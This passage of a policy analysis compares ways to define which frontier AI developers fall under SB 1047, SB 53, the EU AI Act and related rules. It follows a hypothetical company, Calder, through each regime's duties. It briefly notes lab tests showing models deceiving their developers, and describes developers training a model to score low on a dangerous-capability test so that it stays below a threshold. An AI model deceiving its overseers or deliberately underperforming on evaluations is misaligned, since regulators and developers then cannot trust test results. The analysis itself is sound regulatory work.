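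Rebuttal lets a company with a large but weak model contest its classification, so the company has less reason to shrink its training run to stay below the threshold. But rebuttal applies only to models above the threshold. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still fall outside a California-style law, so the regulator would also need the power to bring such models in. Rebuttals also require expert staff on both sides, and a well-funded company can argue longer than a small one.

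Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid the weaknesses of using compute as a proxy for danger. The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 already identifies covered models by their hacking ability. Ability tests would cover Kaplan's sub-10^26 models if they scored high enough, and would leave out a huge model that could do little harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a rule that applies only after a model has shown a dangerous ability starts too late. They see the main value of frontier rules in giving the public and officials evidence before such abilities appear and as they emerge. Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts still disagree about what to measure. For example, it is unclear whether laboratory tests that show a model deceiving its developer predict how it will behave in ordinary use.

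A limit on a test score is also a threshold, and companies could try to stay just below it. A developer could lower its model's score by testing with a small token budget, or by training the model to do badly on that particular test. Even without such tactics, Larkfield might score 49 on a test with a limit of 50, then 51 when it repeated the test the next day.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pre-training loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, to set thresholds. Kaplan describes the idea as a set of "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss improves when algorithms do, so it would reflect progress that a count of operations misses. But a developer learns the loss only from the training run, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies would also have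 to measure it on the same text to make their figures comparable.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier law should apply to the large companies that build the most powerful systems, and to their activities as a whole, rather than to particular models. The test might be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were working at the frontier.

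The proposal draws partly on financial and insurance law, which regulates firms because their products change too quickly for product rules to keep up. Rules about models would also miss risks that have no connection to any particular model, such as a company losing the secret of a better training method or an employee sabotaging the internal systems that safety depends on.

This approach also makes it much easier to tell when a duty begins. Once a company is covered, its duties can apply to whatever it trains, uses internally or updates, so nobody has to decide whether an updated version counts as a new model. Every 2026 Claude model would have been covered, regardless of its total compute.

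Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company-based rules should be the only ones, and they leave open how strict the duties should be. Their proposal also needs a threshold, so companies could try to stay just below it. Spending may be harder to hold down than compute, because a company at the frontier has to keep paying for staff and chips, but accountants have some freedom to decide what counts as AI research. A company could also move work into a separate firm, which SB 53 partly guards against by adding affiliates' revenue together.

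The period over which a law measures spending affects how quickly a company enters or leaves its scope. The July version of the FRONTIER Act treats a developer as large if its AI costs over three years total $1 billion. A company that spent almost nothing for two years and $1 billion in the third would meet that test at once, while a company with otherwise steady costs wouldn't fall below the threshold because of one year of low spending. The three-year total provides much of the stability of an average without the delay that would have exempted Larkfield.

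The harder objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. In SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the California Legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Kaplan's figures suggest this could happen sooner, because if algorithms account for most of the progress, a company with good ideas needs less money. Similarly, backslashN concludes that international agreements relying on monitoring large computing clusters might soon miss what smaller ones can do.

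A threshold based on company size can also cover companies that are nowhere near the frontier, such as a bank that might spend $1 billion a year on fraud detection. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues considered generic company-level thresholds, such as the number of employees, generally undesirable. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is meant only for developers of the most powerful general systems and leaves out tools for single tasks such as processing insurance claims. But to exclude the bank, a law would have to describe those general systems, which brings back part of the problem of defining a frontier model.

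A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses both kinds of test. It lists six measures of a company's scale:

- a market valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- training with more than 10^26 operations
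- more than 500 employees working on AI

The company must also control systems of frontier capability. A new state commission would define that capability threshold, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which describes what appears to be the same measure.

Companies can avoid such a list more easily if a law requires several of its items at once, because staying below one is then enough. If any single item triggers the law, a company has to stay below all of them. SB 1047 required both a compute and a cost threshold to be met, and SB 53's heavier duties require both a compute and a revenue threshold, so both laws are easier to avoid than their individual thresholds suggest. A law that covered any company above 10^26 operations or above a spending limit would reach the developer of efficient frontier models that SB 53 misses, but it would also include some companies that pose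 little danger.

Legislators can also reduce the jump in duties at the threshold. The FRONTIER Act does this by dividing developers into three sizes. California's advisers would go further. Their November 2026 recommendations, which aren't law, call for the state to set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

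If baseline duties apply to every company, none has a reason to stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid them. But if those duties included independent testing at every stage, a five-person start-up would face costs that Anthropic would hardly notice. A lighter baseline, such as a duty to report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, would cost a small firm almost nothing until something went wrong. The heavier duties would still need a threshold, but the state would learn about serious incidents even at companies that stayed below it.

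## One model followed through every rule

Larkfield's model, at 2 × 10^26 operations, was above every compute threshold from the day its managers approved it. The laws differ more in how they treat a model that starts below the American threshold and later crosses it. Calder, another hypothetical American company, is building such a model. The company earned $520 million last year, has never trained a model this large, sells in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

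In December, Calder's managers approve a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations. Training starts on 1 January (month 1) and takes 90 days. Staff begin using the model in April (month 4), and Calder releases it on 1 June (month 6). In August the managers approve reinforcement learning that will use another 3 × 10^25 operations. Calder carries it out in October (month 10), which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and sells the improved version from 1 November. In February (month 14) Calder gives the model a web browser and a tool for running code, and lets it use more computation per answer. In April (month 16) a bank that has licensed the weights fine-tunes its own copy with 1 × 10^25 operations.

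The table treats all four sets of rules as if they were in force together, with their original thresholds. It is based on the assumptions that computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations and that Calder's revenue stays above $500 million. "Open" means the text supports more than one answer.

| Month and event | Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
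|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Calder plans the run | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| 1: training starts | Nothing | Nothing | Open: a published framework, if Calder already intends the October training | Risk assessment and security from now on; safety framework within four weeks of the notice |
| 4: staff use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Open, as in month 1 | Open: this may count as placing on the market |
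| 6: release | Nothing | Nothing | No transparency report | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, model report |
| 8: Calder approves more training | Nothing yet | Open, as in month 10 | Published framework, at once | Risk assessment continues |
| 10: reinforcement learning | Open: a notice on 15 October, if the two rounds count as one run | Open: the model may be covered, but the deadline has passed | Transparency report by 1 November | Updated report and documentation |
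| 14: tools and more inference | Open: perhaps a mention in a quarterly statement | Open: perhaps a new assessment, if the model is covered | Open: a new report, if Calder's own definition requires one | Tests at Calder's trigger points; updated report if its safety case no longer holds |
| 16: the bank fine-tunes | Nothing | Nothing for the bank | Probably nothing for the bank | Open: nothing for the bank if it can estimate the original compute, full duties if it cannot |

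### Seven months with almost no American duties

Until August, only the EU clearly requires anything of Calder. The American rules start at 10^26 operations, and the planned run is a fifth below that. The federal proposal also covered large computing clusters, but Calder would probably fall below that threshold too. To finish in 90 days, the run must sustain about 10^19 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, that requires a cluster with a peak of about 2.6 × 10^19, roughly a quarter of the reporting threshold.

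Calder's true training compute could be above the American threshold. The EU allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and an error that large would put the true figure at 1.04 × 10^26.

Calder's intentions could also change the answer, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the training a developer intends as well as what it has already done. If Calder had already set aside chips for the October training in its December budget, it intended to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations from the start and needed a published framework on 1 January. If its managers first considered the October training in the summer, the framework was due seven months later, in August. Outsiders cannot see the budget papers that would show which date applied.

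Even on the earlier date, users who buy the model in June get no transparency report, because the version on sale then had used only 8 × 10^25 training operations.

In Europe, Calder has to send its notice by mid-December. If it doesn't, the European Commission could designate the model anyway and fine the company for the missing notice. The systemic-risk duties start in January, but the exact date depends on how the law is read. On a strict reading, they start when the run itself passes 10^25 operations, 11 days in. On the Commission's whole-life reading, they start when the run begins.

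Calder's internal use of the model in April is harder to classify. If support staff use it to answer European customers, Calder has arguably placed it on the market, because the Commission counts use in internal processes that are essential to serving others. Calder would then owe its documentation two months before the June release, and would have to publish a summary of the training data before it had announced the model. If only researchers use the model, for experiments, the duties more likely begin in June.

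### October: do two rounds of training add up?

The October training takes the model past 10^26, but the American texts add up compute in different ways.

The federal proposal in the Federal Register (2024) counted each training run separately. Calder's two rounds of training are nine months apart and neither is above 10^26 operations, so it could reasonably report nothing. If the Bureau of Industry and Security treated them as one run, Calder's first notice would be due on 15 October, two weeks after the extra training began. It would report the run again in January, then owe quarterly statements until month 34.

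SB 1047's special rule for fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would not apply to Calder, although Calder uses exactly that amount. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model that the bill already covers, and Calder's June model is too small to be covered. The bill could still cover the fine-tuned model if "trained using" more than 10^26 operations includes work done after release. Calder's total would then cost $110 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. At 90 cents per 10^18 operations, the total would cost $99 million and the bill would not cover the model.

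Even if the bill covered the model, the deadline for the pre-training duties had passed in January. A court could have moved the deadline to the start of the October training, the only date on which Calder could still have complied, but it would have had to write that rule itself.

SB 53 handles the threshold crossing best, since the October training counts and puts the November version over the threshold. The Act calls the older version "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the two versions are different models, though Calder might argue that it has only updated a model already on sale. The November version also cannot be a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, since the June version was not one. It is therefore a new frontier model and needs a report, however Calder defines a substantial change. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also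 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, so the model would reach it in the same month.

This reading works less well if Calder updates the model gradually. Suppose it splits the October training into ten equal steps and sells each version as soon as it is ready. The sixth version has used 9.8 × 10^25 operations in total and the seventh 1.01 × 10^26, so the seventh needs a report even though it may be barely better than the sixth. The last three versions need one only if Calder considers them substantially modified.

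Some customers may also stay on the June version after November. If that version is involved in a critical safety incident, Calder does not have to report it to the state, because SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models that are not frontier models.

The October training does not change whether the EU rules apply to Calder. It used 37.5% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold that would have made another company the provider of a new model. But that test never applies to the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Calder must assess the improved version and update its report before selling it.

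The order of events matters as much as the total number of operations. The next table compares Calder's actual history with one in which the managers approve all 1.1 × 10^26 operations in December, as a single run that finishes before the June release.

| Rules | Two rounds, with the release between them | One run before release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed rule | No notice, or the first on 15 October | First notice on 15 January |
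| SB 1047 | Unclear whether any duty applies | Protocol, security and shutdown capability by 1 January |
| SB 53 | Framework in August, report by 1 November | Framework on 1 January, report by 1 June |
| EU AI Act | Notice by mid-December | Notice by mid-December |

The models on sale in November might be equally capable in both cases, but under SB 53 the public has a report for the first five months of sales in only one. This can happen even if Calder isn't trying to avoid the law, since developers commonly keep training a model after releasing it.

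### New tools, and a bank's own copy

The February update uses no training compute, so it adds nothing to the model's total. That no longer matters for Calder's European duties, because the model passed the threshold long ago and Calder can name new tools as a trigger point for tests under the Code. If Calder didn't do this, the update could require a new report only if Calder concluded that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer held.

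SB 1047 counted "providing the model with access to tools or data" as a modification, and a modified copy as a derivative of the original. A developer had to assess its covered model before making a derivative commercially available. It is unclear whether Calder could rely on an assessment from the previous autumn or needed a new one, but the bill did not require a second signed statement to the Attorney General. Under SB 53, the answer depends on Calder's framework. A company that defined substantial modification by training compute would have no duties to meet in February.

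The bank's duties in April depend largely on what it knows about Calder's compute. The bank used about 9% as much compute as went into the November version, far below the EU's one-third threshold. But if Calder keeps its total secret and the bank cannot estimate it, a fallback threshold applies, and the bank's compute is three times that threshold. The bank would then become the provider of a model presumed to carry systemic risk, and would have to send a notice and assess the risks.

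Under SB 1047, the bank's copy would be neither a new covered model nor, under the fine-tuning clause, a derivative, because the bank's work costs exactly $10 million, not more. Under SB 53, the bank has used a tenth of the computing power that makes a company a frontier developer.

### The case for and against each date

A duty triggered at the start of training gives officials time to prepare. Erben and colleagues point out that if a regulator needs four weeks to prepare its tests, it needs notice at least four weeks before the model is finished. Calder's December notice arrives more than three months before staff use the model and more than five months before release.

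But the notice contains little more than a number, and by November that number is 3 × 10^25 too low. Any assessment of what the model can do comes under a later duty.

Release is a better trigger for duties to publish. Everyone can see when it happens, and by then the developer has finished its tests and outsiders can compare its documents with the product. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI depended on such a comparison. A deadline at release is also easy to enforce, because a missing report is obvious that day.

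However, a duty due at release in June comes two months after Calder starts using the model internally. It could not help if an employee misused the model in April or the model damaged the company's systems. A report written for June also describes a version that most customers stop using in November.

A law could instead attach the duty to the first internal use, as SB 1047 did for the models it covered. This matches the risk more closely because people start to rely on the model then. Calder's first use for real work might be an engineer asking the model to fix a billing program. Nobody outside the company would know, and the company might not have recorded the date. Enforcement would need access logs or an evaluator on site.

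Continuous duties cover April, October and February without anyone having to decide whether the model is new. They handle frequent updates best, but they are hard to check. If an official asked Calder on an ordinary day in March whether it was complying, Calder would describe its internal processes. The Code's dated steps help because they produce documents that an official can ask for.

Regulators also have better ways to check a compute total than to check conduct. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies report two separate estimates, and that officials investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Those checks might expose Calder if it left out the October training, but they would not reveal whether anyone had seriously considered the risks of the February tools. Cloud companies' records could also confirm a total, but Erben and colleagues find it unclear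 whether the EU has the legal power to obtain them.

A calendar duty avoids arguments about whether a change was large enough. If Calder updates its European report for the November version, the next six-monthly update is due by 1 May, so it should cover the February tools at most three months after their release. The weakness of this approach is that customers will have had the tools for that whole time.

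### What regulators can handle, and what companies pay

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total and expected it to cover at most 15 companies. Split among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or two working weeks per quarterly filing. At $300 an hour, each company would spend about $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that has just spent $80 million on a training run. The bureau was forecasting for a rule that never took effect, and its estimate covers the paperwork, not tests or audits.

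Continuous safety work is much more expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's tighter internal monitoring in 2026 added about 20% to its compute costs. A similar increase for Calder's first run would be $16 million. No law described here requires that particular monitoring, and Calder's model may not need it. But the comparison suggests that a rule's cost depends much more on the work it requires than on how often a company has to file.

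The regulators' own capacity is a tighter limit. The AI Office could send questions to more than 30 companies within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, but evaluating 30 models would take far longer. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year near the frontier. If one team needs a month for a full review, reviewing each model once would take that team 14 to 16 months. Calder's model would need three reviews: one at release, one in November and one for the new tools. If every model needed three, the regulator would need about four teams to keep up.

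Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

Under the change, the Commission would get its notice about Calder in August, two months after release, and no systemic-risk duty would apply to the June version unless officials designated it. This is a serious objection because, as Kaplan disclosed, most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. A better way to save capacity would be to keep the lower threshold for the short notice, which takes almost no effort to read, and to use test results to choose which models to evaluate.

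### Why enacted laws mix timings, and where the mixtures fail

SB 53 and the EU Act both use several timings because their duties have different purposes. The public needs information when a product is released, officials need it earlier to prepare, and a company can only control its risks by working on them continuously. A full assessment is too expensive to do more than a few times a year, so legislators tie it to dates, while cheaper duties, such as reporting incidents, apply throughout. The mix is also partly political, since SB 53's timings are what remained after a veto and late amendments.

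Combining duties with different timings doesn't guarantee full coverage, because each duty also depends on who is covered and how the law measures it. A deadline at the start of training fails when the model can cross the threshold later, as under SB 1047. Legislators could avoid this by setting the deadline before the round of training expected to take the total past the threshold.

SB 53 requires a report at release and when the model changes enough to meet a threshold the developer sets. This covers the October training but can miss the February tools. A model can therefore become more dangerous twice in five months and need only one report.

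The EU's mixture depends on its lower threshold more than the table suggests. If every figure in Calder's example were ten times smaller, the model would not reach the EU threshold until October, and the June release would bring documentation duties but no systemic-risk assessment. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) note in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that providers of models below the threshold have no comparable duty to monitor them after release or to report serious incidents. For the smaller model, this gap would last from June until Calder decided on the extra training.

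The bank's copy also falls into a gap between companies. Calder assesses the model it sells, but the bank does not have to assess what its fine-tuning changed. Meyers and colleagues also find that the Act does not require providers of models without systemic risk and the companies building on them to share information about serious incidents. They would keep one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale, and afterwards require every company in the chain to share what the others need to know. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or advised the project, and both might prefer shared duties to heavier ones on suppliers. The proposal is still sensible here because each side has information the other lacks. Calder would tell the bank what it learned from testing the February tools, and the bank would tell Calder if its altered copy began to misbehave.
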